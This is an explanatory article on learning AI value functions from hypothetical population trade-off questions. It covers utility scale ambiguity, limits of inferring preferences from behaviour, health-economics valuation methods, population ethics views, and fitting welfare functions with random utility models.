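# Eliciting utility functions for AI value learning from hypothetical population trade-offs

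## Why a machine might learn values from hypothetical questions

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from evidence, instead of having a programmer write its goal by hand. One source of evidence is people's answers to questions about imaginary choices. A researcher might ask whether a world of 2 million people who live well is better than a world of 5 million people who live less well. If the respondent picks the smaller world, the machine lowers its confidence in every candidate formula that ranks the larger world higher. After many such comparisons, it can settle on a formula and use it to rank worlds that nobody was asked about.

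A utility function is a formula that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A machine with such a formula can score each of its options and choose the one with the highest score. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most current methods of aligning AI with human wishes assume that a utility function, or a reward function (much the same thing, but scored action by action), describes human preferences well enough for a machine to optimise it.

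Economists divide the evidence for such a function into revealed preferences, which they infer from choices people actually made, such as paying more for a house on a quiet street, and stated preferences, which they infer from answers to questions, usually hypothetical ones. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, distinguish choices in actual markets from choices in surveys. The question about the two worlds can only yield a stated preference.

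### What a utility scale fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose someone prefers outcome A to B and B to C. You can represent this with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or with 100, 2 and 1. *Utility Engineering* (2025) notes that a set of preferences defines a utility function only up to monotonic transformation. This means any renumbering that keeps the order represents the preferences equally well, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning yet.

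Gambles give meaning to the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. If the respondent values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities (the expected utility property) and is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility must be exactly halfway between those of A and C. The scale 3, 2, 1 meets this condition, but 100, 2, 1 does not.

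Even then, the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary. The scales 30, 20, 10 and 103, 102, 101 fit the same answers as 3, 2, 1, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. This does no harm when only one person is involved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, class it as an unproblematic ambiguity because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order of preference.

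The problem arises when someone adds up different people's utilities. Suppose Ann wants a park and Ben wants a library, and each gets 1 for the project they want and 0 for the other, so the totals tie. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten doesn't change his ranking, but the library now wins by ten to one, and nothing Ben could say about his own preferences would show which unit was right. The zero point causes a separate problem when populations differ in size. Raising everyone's welfare score by 5 adds 10 million points to a world of 2 million people and 25 million to a world of 5 million.

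Asking more questions of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pairwise answers identify only differences in reward, up to a choice of scale, and only over the range of comparisons that people faced. It concludes that a learned reward cannot be treated as a measure of welfare without a reason to interpret it that way.

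### What behaviour cannot settle

A machine could also learn values by watching what people do instead of asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method, infers from people's actions a reward function that would make those actions sensible. It can work very well when there are many choices to observe. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its largest published application, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

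But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the standard model, an observer can infer only the difference in value between two options from the ratio of the chances that a person chooses each. Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour in the setting where the observer collected the data but different behaviour in another setting. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that the person chooses as the model assumes.

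Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that proviso. In their set-up, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's wants into actions and includes any biases and slips. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation, and has to find a p and an R such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. So an observer who knew everything a person would ever do could not rule out any reward function, and a machine that maximised one of the compatible functions could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

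When a man leaves an office for a better-paid job in a mine, his behaviour fits at least three explanations. He may care more about the money than the danger and have chosen well, or he may care more about the danger and have misjudged it. The third explanation, which is implausible, is that he wants less money and more safety but always picks the option he considers worst.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. The shortest descriptions include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and acts anyway, or a person who wants exactly whatever they happen to do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible description is longer than these. Reversing both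 the reward function and the planner in the sensible description produces the same behaviour with a program that is hardly longer, so simplicity is not enough to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people plausibly want and how they err that cannot be derived from the observations.

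*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much an observer's inferences about a person's preferences depend on the errors the person is assumed to make. An observer who assumes only that the person gradually learns to choose well can infer the person's favourite action in each situation, but in general not how the remaining actions compare. If the observer instead assumes that people choose worse options less often, by a known formula, the observer can use their mistakes to estimate the whole reward function.

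*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that a longer record of behaviour does not solve the problem either. If a person leaves the same archive of behaviour in two possible worlds but prefers different actions in each, any method that relies on the archive alone will fail at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the archive grows. A direct and reliable statement from the person can show which world is the real one.

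The argument depends on the answers being reliable. An answer is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too, and a respondent could mean the opposite of everything they say. Asking helps because it needs a more modest assumption, that people who call one outcome better than another usually mean it and are usually right about their own view. Even this assumption is open to question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

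### The case for asking

A machine has little behaviour to learn from when it comes to populations, because almost nobody chooses between one population and another. The nearest real decisions listed in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, are how many children to have, how much to invest against climate change and how seriously to take the risk of human extinction. Parents deciding whether to have a third child are thinking about sleep, money and the two children they already have, so it is hard to infer from their decision whether they think an additional happy life makes the world better.

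A hypothetical question can remove all of that. *The utility curve of the human population*, a LessWrong post about how the value of human lives depends on their number, argued that an additional person is worth more than their own happiness because they also become someone's friend, colleague or spouse. One commenter replied that philosophers usually add one person at an assumed standard of living and hold nearly everything else constant. A researcher could reasonably want to know the value of an additional person with or without their effects on others, and can ask about either, but real births always combine the person's own life with those effects.

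Environmental economists have dealt with a similar gap for decades. People may care that a wilderness survives even if they will never visit it, and no market records this. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) reports that he and his colleagues surveyed the American public after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 and estimated that people would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Other economists counted the direct losses from missed recreation in Prince William Sound and arrived at $4 million. Carson adds that if nobody asks people what such an item is worth to them, a cost-benefit analysis treats it as worth either nothing or an unlimited amount. Similarly, if designers give a machine no evidence about how people value population size, it will still weigh numbers of people, using a default that nobody chose.

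Even where real choices exist, they may be no better as evidence than hypothetical ones. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the standard way of valuing longer life, which is to measure how much extra workers are paid to do dangerous jobs. The workers who accept such jobs do not have typical preferences, and the jobs differ from safe ones in ways not recorded in the data. The method also requires workers to weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. Weak self-control and inattention also affect choices, so someone who considers life priceless may still forget to wear a seatbelt. These are reasons to ask people about whole lives directly, as Jagelka and colleagues did with written life stories.

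Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, generalize this point by separating revealed preferences, which explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Five conditions make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects spread over time. Asking people what they prefer is one of the six approaches they discuss for identifying normative preferences.

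### The case against

Two of those five conditions also count against population questions. The questions are complex, and nobody has experience comparing worlds. The traditional complaint, made in the Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification*, is that survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong and so have little reason to make the mental effort that accuracy takes.

Carson replies that whether respondents have a reason to answer carefully depends on the survey. If they believe that the government may act on the results, and that they would then have to pay through taxes or bills, a properly designed yes-or-no question gives them the same incentives as a binding ballot. With hypothetical population trade-offs, respondents can believe that a machine will act on their answers, but they won't have to pay for 3 million extra people.

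A deeper objection is that people may have no settled preferences about unfamiliar goods and may make up their answers on the spot. Some critics conclude this from the inconsistency of survey answers, but economists still dispute it. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answered the critics point by point but did not call the matter settled. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* collects anomalies that appear in both surveys and real decisions, so at least some of the inconsistency comes from people rather than from the way they are studied. How far survey answers differ from actions is a separate empirical question.

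There is some evidence that people's answers to hard moral questions have structure. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fitted a simple utility function to each participant's answers about heart transplants, then tested it on ten more random questions answered by the same person. The functions predicted the participant's answer 75.8 per cent of the time on average, under a strict rule that counted "too close to call" as an exact tie. If participants had invented each answer afresh, their answers would be much harder to predict. However, the figure excludes people who quit early, and it shows only that a person's answers are consistent with one another, not that they accurately reflect what the person values.

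Transplant patients are easy to picture, but a commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that any short question could stand for outcomes as large as the future of a population. The real alternatives are too big for anyone to comprehend, so whoever writes the question has to simplify them, and the answer is then about the simplified version. This seems the hardest objection to fix by redesigning the question, because people couldn't answer it without the simplification.

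### Three ways to value a population

A machine needs candidate formulas before it can learn from the question about the two worlds. On the welfare scale used here, zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The 2 million people each have welfare 10, and the 5 million each have welfare 5.

On the total view, a population with a greater sum of welfare is better. The smaller world has 2 million people at welfare 10, for a total of 20 million, and the larger has 5 million people at welfare 5, for a total of 25 million, so the larger is better. The total view also implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than any given number of people with excellent lives, which is known as the repugnant conclusion.

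On the average view, a population is better the higher its welfare per person. The smaller world is therefore better, because it scores 10 and the larger one scores 5.

A critical level is the welfare a new life must exceed for adding it to count as an improvement. *Population Ethics* gives the formula N × (Q − α), where N is the number of people, Q is their average welfare and α is the critical level. With α at 3, the smaller world scores 2 × (10 − 3) = 14 and the larger scores 5 × (5 − 3) = 10. Adding a person at welfare 2 would lower the score, even though their life is worth living. The total view is the special case where α is zero.

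So the respondent who picked the smaller world has contradicted the total view and every critical level below 5/3, the level at which the two worlds tie. The answer fits both the average view and a critical level of 3. Another question can separate these two views. Would adding 1 million people at welfare 5 to the smaller world improve it, if nobody already there were affected? The average would drop from 10 to about 8.3, while the critical-level score would rise from 14 to 16.

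All of this depends on where the researcher sets zero on the welfare scale. If the researcher set every welfare score 3 points too high, a respondent who held the total view would give the same answers as someone with a critical level of 3. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the comparisons alone, and so has to establish separately which lives respondents regard as neutral.

### From question to objective

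*What are human values* (2024) divides aligning a model with human values into eliciting the values, reconciling them into a training target, and training the model on that target. To apply this to populations, a researcher describes two or more populations and asks people which is better. A statistical model that allows for error turns each person's answers into a welfare function, which is a utility function over whole populations. The machine chooses the next question based on what remains uncertain. Someone then has to decide how to combine the welfare functions of people who disagree. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an early proposal, averaged scores between 0 and 1. The designers then give the machine the combined function as its objective.

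## The types of question and what each one measures

Health economists were turning answers to hypothetical questions into numbers long before anyone thought of using the numbers in AI. They use these numbers to compare treatments with different effects, such as curing blindness and preventing deaths. The results are usually expressed in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of that. *Toward a More Universal Approach in Health Valuation* sorts the questions by what the respondent trades: risk in the standard gamble, time in the time trade-off, and numbers of people in the person trade-off. A fourth type is a direct choice between two populations, like the one between worlds of 2 million and 5 million people.

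The standard gamble and the time trade-off concern one person's life, usually the respondent's own. The person trade-off and the direct choice concern other people and how many there are.

### The standard gamble

Suppose you can either live the rest of your life blind or have an operation that restores your sight with probability p and otherwise kills you at once. At what value of p would you find it hard to choose?

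If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, an operation with probability p of full health and 1 − p of death has a utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A respondent who can't choose between the operation and blindness must also value blindness at p. In an example in *The social value of a QALY*, the respondent finds the choice difficult at a probability of 0.95, so the illness has a utility of 0.95.

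The answer depends on both how bad the respondent thinks blindness is and how much they dislike risk. Two people may dread blindness equally, but the more cautious one will demand better odds and so appear to mind it less. Harvey and Østerdal (2006), in *Cardinal Scales for Public Health Evaluation*, therefore distinguish scales that depend on attitudes to risk from scales of preference intensity, which measure how strongly someone prefers one state to another. Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, add that people may give too much weight to certainty, which would make blindness, the certain option, look better than they think it is.

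### The time trade-off

In the time trade-off, which removes the risk, respondents say how many years in full health, followed by death, would be as good as 10 years of blindness, followed by death. If the answer is x years and the period of illness is t years, the illness scores x/t, so an answer of 8 years gives blindness a score of 0.8. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* explains that t is conventionally 10 in studies using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions such as pain and mobility.

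Dividing x by t assumes that the respondent values every year equally. Someone who cares more about the next few years than about later ones gives up later years more readily, and so appears to mind blindness more than they do.

The division also fails for a state that a respondent considers worse than death, because any number of healthy years is better than living in that state. One remedy is to put 10 healthy years before the 10 years of illness. If the respondent thinks this sequence is as good as 4 healthy years, then 10 + 10v = 4, where v is the value of the illness, so v = −0.6. Adding healthy years for every state caused serious framing effects, so the composite method adds them only for states worse than death.

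These answers already influence public decisions. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) used the composite method in interviews with 1,200 adults, who each valued 10 health states. The worst state the questionnaire can describe received a value of −0.567. NICE, which appraises medicines for the health service in England, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values (ABPI, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026).

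A time trade-off doesn't measure how someone would choose between groups of different sizes. Someone can say that 8 healthy years are as good as 10 blind ones in their own life and still refuse to save 8 sighted strangers ahead of 10 blind strangers.

### The person trade-off

In a person trade-off, respondents compare outcomes for strangers. Suppose one programme saves 500 people from death but leaves them blind, and another saves fewer people but returns them to full health. How many people would the second programme have to save for the two to be equally good?

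Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, trace the method to a paper that Patrick, Bush and Chen published in 1973. Its usual formula is:

n/m = (V(x) − V(w)) / (V(z) − V(y))

The first programme helps m people by moving each from health state w to health state x, and the second helps n people by moving each from y to z. The function V assigns a value to each health state. The formula comes from setting the total benefits equal, m × (V(x) − V(w)) = n × (V(z) − V(y)), and rearranging.

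In the example, w and y are death (value 0), x is blindness, and z is full health (value 1). If the respondent says that saving 100 people who will be in full health is as good as saving 500 who will be blind, then 100/500 = (V(x) − 0) / (1 − 0), so life with blindness has a value of 1/5.

The same formula applies to questions about prevention. Baron and Ubel describe a respondent who considers preventing 250 cases of blindness as good as preventing 100 deaths. The loss from blindness is then 100/250, or 0.4, of the loss from death, so blindness has a value of 0.6.

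Many people resist using the formula when lives are at stake because they think a disabled person's life is as much worth saving as anyone else's. But if saving 100 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 people without it, the formula gives paraplegia a value of 1, the same as full health. Curing paraplegia would then do no good, which hardly anyone believes. Ubel, Nord and colleagues (2000) call this problem the "QALY trap" in *Improving value measurement in cost-effectiveness analysis*.

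The weaker formula that Doctor and colleagues give avoids the trap:

n/m = U(w, x) / U(y, z)

U(w, x) is the value of the whole improvement from w to x, which need not equal the difference between the values of the two states. A respondent can therefore say that rescuing someone from death is worth 1 whether or not they have paraplegia, and that curing paraplegia is worth 0.3. These values sum to 1.3, which is more than the 1 for moving from death to full health, but the weaker formula doesn't require the steps to sum to the value of the whole move. The value of a rescue can then reflect a concern for fairness, the idea that everyone has an equal claim to be rescued.

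The weaker formula requires a longer questionnaire. If there are ten health states, and death and full health have fixed values, the usual formula needs eight more values, and a researcher can then calculate the value of every improvement by subtraction. With the weaker formula, one of the 45 possible improvements serves as the unit, and the researcher would have to ask about the other 44 separately.

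Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, checked whether fairness affects the answers by asking 64 members of the American public to think aloud. In the time trade-off, someone might say that 40 healthy years are as good as 50 years with paraplegia, which gives paraplegia a score of 0.8. If that person only wanted to produce as much health as possible, they should judge saving 125 people with paraplegia to be as good as saving 100 people without it. They should also judge curing 500 people of the spinal injury that causes paraplegia to be as good as saving 100 lives.

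Damschroder and colleagues had 22 participants compare two life-saving treatments. Of these, 5 per cent brought up principles such as equality or avoiding discrimination during the time trade-off, and 68 per cent did so during the person trade-off. People mentioned these principles less often when the treatments cured patients instead of saving their lives. The researchers excluded two people who objected to the questions, one of whom compared them to being asked which child you love more.

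### The conditions the formulas need

Doctor and colleagues worked out exactly what a respondent must believe for each formula to describe their views. They assumed, among other things, that respondents follow expected utility, that some pair of numbers always makes two programmes equally good, and that people whose health doesn't change make no difference. They then identified three conditions.

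Marginality means that only each person's own chances matter, not how they are linked to other people's. For example, two equally large groups are in poor health, and a coin toss decides whether both or neither recover under policy A, and which one recovers under policy B. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance of recovery under either policy, so marginality requires indifference between them. But a reasonable person could prefer B because it is certain to help somebody, and another could prefer A because it never leaves one group worse off than the other.

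Under anonymity, it doesn't matter who receives an improvement. Someone who thinks a country owes its wounded veterans treatment before other patients would violate this condition.

Additivity means that an improvement can be divided among patients without changing its total value. Suppose one patient is in fair health and another is in poor health. Under additivity, moving the first from fair to good and the second from poor to fair is exactly as good as moving only the second, from poor to good. A person who wants every patient to get something would disagree, because only the first option helps both.

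The first theorem is that, given the background assumptions, marginality and anonymity hold if and only if the weaker formula does. Marginality lets us write a policy's value as a sum with one term per person, and anonymity means that the same function gives every term. People whose health stays the same contribute zero, so m people who improve from w to x contribute m × U(w, x), which gives the formula.

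The second theorem adds an additivity condition, which yields the usual formula. Additivity means that the value of going from w to x plus the value of going from x to full health equals the value of going straight from w to full health. The value of any improvement is then the difference between the values of two states. Both theorems hold in both directions, so if a respondent breaks one of the conditions, the corresponding formula gives the wrong values for their answers.

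The theorems also limit how much concern for fairness the method can capture. Advocates of person trade-offs have often hoped that the answers would reflect people's concern about how health is distributed. The weaker formula can give a rescue extra value, but both formulas require marginality, which rules out any preference about whether the two groups' outcomes are correlated.

### Testing the conditions

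In an online experiment, Doctor and colleagues asked 113 students (30 at the University of Southern California and 83 at Erasmus University Rotterdam) about the first two policies and the additivity example. They also asked a second marginality question, in which one group started in fair health and the other in poor health. Under policy A, a coin toss decided whether both groups moved up one step or neither did, and under policy B it decided which one of the groups moved up. Participants could choose either policy or call them equally good, which is the answer the conditions require.

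About 40 per cent of respondents were indifferent in each marginality test, but only about 25 per cent were indifferent in both. Among those with a preference, more chose policy B, under which some group always benefits, than policy A, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the additivity test, a majority chose the policy that gave both groups something, and the difference was statistically significant.

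Participants might have failed the marginality tests because they misjudged what a 50 per cent chance is worth. To check this, Doctor and colleagues used gambles over numbers of lives saved to find the probability that each participant treated as an even chance. The median was 0.50 and the mean 0.55, so most people were close to 0.50. Even among the thirty participants at exactly 0.50, only slightly more than half satisfied marginality in both tests.

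When participants saw the first question again with their personal probability in place of 50 per cent, support for marginality fell further, and most preferred the policy that helped both groups or neither. Doctor and colleagues treat this result with caution because the personal probability came from a chain of difficult questions, and errors could have built up.

The experiment was small and its participants were students. Its test was so strict that even a very slight lean towards one policy counted as breaking the condition, so the results don't show how wrong the final weights would be. People who broke marginality disagreed about which policy was better, so some of their errors might cancel in an average. But most people who broke additivity leaned the same way, and averaging would not remove that shared lean. This is a bigger problem for the usual formula than for the weaker one.

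### Østerdal's Pareto objection

Østerdal (2004), in *QALYs, person trade-offs, and the Pareto principle*, argues that even if the answers were perfectly consistent, a sum of QALYs that used the resulting weights would usually violate the Pareto principle. Under this principle, a change that is better for at least one person and worse for nobody is an improvement.

A hypothetical patient can have either 10 years with paraplegia or 9 years in full health, and the choice affects nobody else. The patient values a year with paraplegia at 0.8 of a healthy year, so the options are worth 8 and 9, and the patient prefers the 9 healthy years. The public thinks that lives with paraplegia deserve nearly equal priority, so its person trade-offs give paraplegia a weight of 0.95. With that weight, the options score 9.5 and 9, so a machine that maximised the total would choose the 10 years with paraplegia,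 against the patient's wishes.

Østerdal proves that a welfare function of this kind satisfies the Pareto principle only if every individual's own preferences follow the same formula with the same weights. But people proposed person trade-offs because they expected the answers to differ from individuals' valuations of their own health. If the answers do differ, a welfare function that takes its weights from them will sometimes override what everyone affected wants, and if they don't, using person trade-offs doesn't change the weights.

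Østerdal stresses that the fault lies in how the weights are used, and shows how to combine the two kinds of question. Suppose people value a year with some illness at half a healthy year in a time trade-off, but in a person trade-off they judge a year of life for 1,500 people with the illness to be as good as a year for 1,000 healthy people. If they only added up QALYs, they would require 2,000 people with the illness. He keeps the individual value of 1/2 and raises it to a power β before adding, so that 1,000 = 1,500 × (1/2)^β and β is about 0.58. Because β is less than 1, additional health counts for less when it goes to someone who already has more of it. The person trade-off then measures the public's aversion to inequality, and each patient's ranking of their own options doesn't change.

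In *The value of life* (2003), Nord, Menzel and Richardson had already answered a similar complaint from the economist Magnus Johannesson. They had proposed counting every year of life gained by a disabled person as 1, provided that the person prefers living in that state to being dead. They replied that the conflict between individual and social preferences comes from the preferences people really have, and that it matters much less in practice than Johannesson suggested.

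A proof by Hasman and Østerdal (2004) supports the first half of that defence. Under mild assumptions, the principle that everyone is equally entitled to continued life conflicts with even a weak version of the Pareto principle, so changing the questionnaire would not remove the conflict. Both principles can hold if A and B can be equally good, and B and C equally good, without A and C being equally good. A utility function rules this out, because options with the same utility are always equally good.

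### What person trade-offs leave out

Answers to person trade-offs shift with wording, and the ratios often fail to multiply consistently across a chain of questions. Even if every answer were stable, the method would not capture some people's views. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade Off*, point out that a respondent who always favours one group, however small it becomes, has no exchange rate to measure. When participants in a study by Damschroder and colleagues struggled to name a figure, the interviewers searched for one from an upper limit of 6 billion, roughly the world's population at the time. The formula also assumes that small benefits to many people add up to a large benefit for a few, which some people deny is ever possible.

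The person trade-off's biggest limitation for population questions is that the same people exist whichever programme the respondent picks. The total view and the average view always rank populations of the same size identically, so a person trade-off can't distinguish between them. It also can't measure a critical level, because the zero on its scale is death, and someone can think a life is well worth saving without thinking that adding another life like it would make the world better.

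### The direct choice between two populations

A direct choice question can ask the respondent to compare worlds in which different people exist, such as one with 2 million people at welfare 10 and one with 5 million people at welfare 5. Picking the better world is easier than naming a number, but a single answer yields only an inequality between the two worlds' utilities.

A series of choices can narrow this down to a number. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (Fang, Su and Wu, 2025) did this for a person trade-off with 500 Chinese adults. One question offered 20 more years of life for each of 5 people or 10 more years for each of 100. If respondents chose the larger group, it was cut to 50, and the halving continued until the range was about five people wide, when they named the exact number. Someone who only cared about the total years gained would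 have settled on 10 people, but 79 per cent of respondents did not simply maximise the total.

The method would keep the smaller of the two worlds fixed and vary the size of the larger one. Suppose the respondent finds them equally good when the larger world has N million people. If the respondent's critical level is α, then 2 × (10 − α) = N × (5 − α), so α = (5N − 20) / (N − 2). Indifference at 4 million people gives a critical level of 0, which is the total view, and indifference at 7 million gives a critical level of 3. A respondent who holds the average view will not be indifferent at any N.

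The number still depends on the formula. Indifference at 7 million fits a critical level of 3, but it also fits a formula that has no critical level and multiplies average welfare by the number of people raised to the power 0.55. Both fit equally well. Under the second formula, adding people always makes a world better if average welfare is positive and stays the same, but each additional person adds less as the population grows. Telling the two formulas apart takes more questions with different population sizes and welfare levels.

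Either-or choices also have no natural anchors. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* used them alongside time trade-offs to value health in England, and explains that a time trade-off places each state on a scale with fixed points at 0 and 1, whereas choices only give values relative to one another. In population questions, the researcher supplies the welfare scores of 10 and 5, and the respondent must imagine what a life at each level is like. If they imagine a life at 5 as miserable, they may choose the smaller world for that reason, whatever they think about the number of people.

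## Fitting a welfare function to the answers

Researchers look for the welfare function that makes a person's answers most probable, allowing for some of the answers to be mistakes. If respondents never made mistakes, researchers could use each answer to rule out every function that ranks the two populations the other way, until few were left. But people misread questions, change their minds and click the wrong button. One such answer can rule out the correct function, and a second can leave none.

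### Choices with random error

A random utility model is a statistical model in which people choose the option they value more, but with random error. Suppose a respondent's true values for two worlds are V(A) and V(B). The respondent perceives each value plus a random error and picks the world with the larger sum. They usually pick the world they value more, but the errors can change their choice, especially when V(A) and V(B) are close.

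The exact probability depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / σ))

Here σ is the size of the errors. A respondent who values the two worlds equally picks A half the time. If A is better by 1σ, they pick it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3σ, 95 per cent. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. According to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), Daniel McFadden formalized random utility models in 1974 and extended the logistic formula to choices among more than two options.

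*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ((V(A) − V(B)) / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The logistic and normal curves are almost the same for close decisions but differ for easy ones. If both are scaled to give the better option a 73 per cent chance at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 6 the chance of the worse choice is about 1 in 400 under the logistic model and about 1 in 9,000 under the normal model. A single very uncharacteristic answer therefore distorts the estimates more under the normal model.

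Either model makes the gaps between utilities meaningful without using gambles, because the frequency of someone's mistakes shows how close in value they find the options. But this works only if the assumed error formula is right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the error formula is a planner, and adopting it is a normative assumption. If people consistently favour, say, the option on the left, a model with purely random errors will treat that bias as part of what they value.

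*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in value between the options, and that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Both assumptions fail in practice. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* relaxes a different assumption by estimating the shape of the probability curve from the data instead of fixing it.

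### Finding the most likely values

Maximum likelihood fits these models by choosing the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. For example, a respondent might prefer 2 million people at welfare 10 to 5 million at welfare 5, and also think that adding 1 million people at welfare 5 would improve the smaller world. Assuming σ is 5, we can compare critical levels of 0 and 3 by how probable each makes these answers.

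With a critical level of 3, the smaller world scores 14 and the larger 10, a gap that gives the first answer a probability of 0.69. Adding the extra million raises the score by 2, so the second answer has a probability of 0.60, and the probability of both is 0.69 × 0.60 = 0.41. With a critical level of 0, the smaller world scores 5 less than the larger, and the two probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, which multiply to 0.20. The two answers together are therefore about twice as probable with a critical level of 3 as with 0.

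The probability is highest, at 0.44, for a critical level of about 4.5. It is only slightly lower, at 0.41, for a critical level of 3, so two answers are far too few to tell 3 from 4.5. In practice, a computer maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which peaks at the same values as their product, and estimates σ at the same time.

### The same model in AI training

Developers use the same mathematics to train chatbots. They show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give responses scores that predict these choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard procedure as maximum likelihood under a random utility model, usually Bradley–Terry. Researchers have also fitted random utility models to the choices of language models.

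Like other utilities inferred from pairwise choices, a reward model's scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how it affects behaviour.

Comparisons between populations of different sizes can fix the zero of the utility scale. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics: A Position-Based Axiomatic Approach*, consider a planner who ranks populations by how many people are in each position in life. They assume that the planner can rank all populations consistently, that adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which is better, and that enough small improvements can outweigh any large loss. They prove that a planner meets these conditions exactly when each position can be given a number such that the better population always has the higher sum. The numbers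 are unique except for their unit. Adding a positive constant to all of them would favour larger populations, so the planner's choices also determine the zero. On this account, the zero is the critical level, the position where an extra person makes the population neither better nor worse.

The average view breaks the second condition. It ranks one person at 10 above two people at 9, but if ten people at 0 join each population, the averages become 0.9 and 1.5 and the ranking reverses. The third condition is also open to objection. Rusonik and Gilboa note that under it, enough people earning $1,100 a month instead of $1,000 would outweigh a death.

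Developers usually pool many people's comparisons to train one reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that the result depends on how the developers sampled people and combined their answers, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Developers could instead fit a separate function to each person's answers.

### Allanson and Robson's experiment

Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, fitted a welfare function to answers about population size, inequality and health. They recruited British adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, in August 2022 and paid them £5 each for about half an hour. Of the 138 people who finished, 23 got fewer than three of the five tutorial questions right, which left a main sample of 115.

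In each of 22 scenarios, the participant used sliders to divide a budget between two groups of imaginary people who all lived for 80 years. Health ran from 0, the worst the participant could imagine, to 100, the best. The screen showed each group's health as a bar, along with the total, average and minimum health as the sliders moved.

In one scenario, two groups of 3 million people start at a health of 10, and the budget is 90 units. Each unit raises everyone's health by 1 point in the first group but by only 0.25 in the second. Spending the whole budget on the first group gives the highest possible total health, with the groups at 100 and 10. Spending 18 units on the first group and 72 on the second leaves both at 28.

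The first five scenarios had groups of equal size and the next five had groups of unequal size. In the last twelve, only one group existed at first, and participants could tick a box to bring a second group into existence at a health of 0 and then split the budget between the two. For example, 2 million people start at a health of 10, another 4 million could exist, and each of the 90 units in the budget raises health by 1 point in either group. If the participant leaves the box unticked, 2 million people end up at 100. If they tick it and equalise health, 6 million people end up at 50.

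### The formula and its three parameters

Allanson and Robson assumed that each participant was trying to maximise:

W = N^β × (h − τ)

N is the number of people, and β sets how much that number matters. When β is 1, W is multiplied by N, as on the total view, and when β is 0, N has no effect, as on the average view. τ is the critical level.

The term h is the equally distributed equivalent level of health, meaning the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. It depends on ε, which measures aversion to inequality:

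h = (sum over groups of (n/N) × (group's health)^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

In this formula, n is the size of each group. Suppose half the population has a health of 40 and half has 80. If ε is 0, inequality doesn't matter and h is the ordinary average, 60. If ε is 2, h is 53.3. As ε rises towards infinity, h falls towards 40, the health of the worse-off group.

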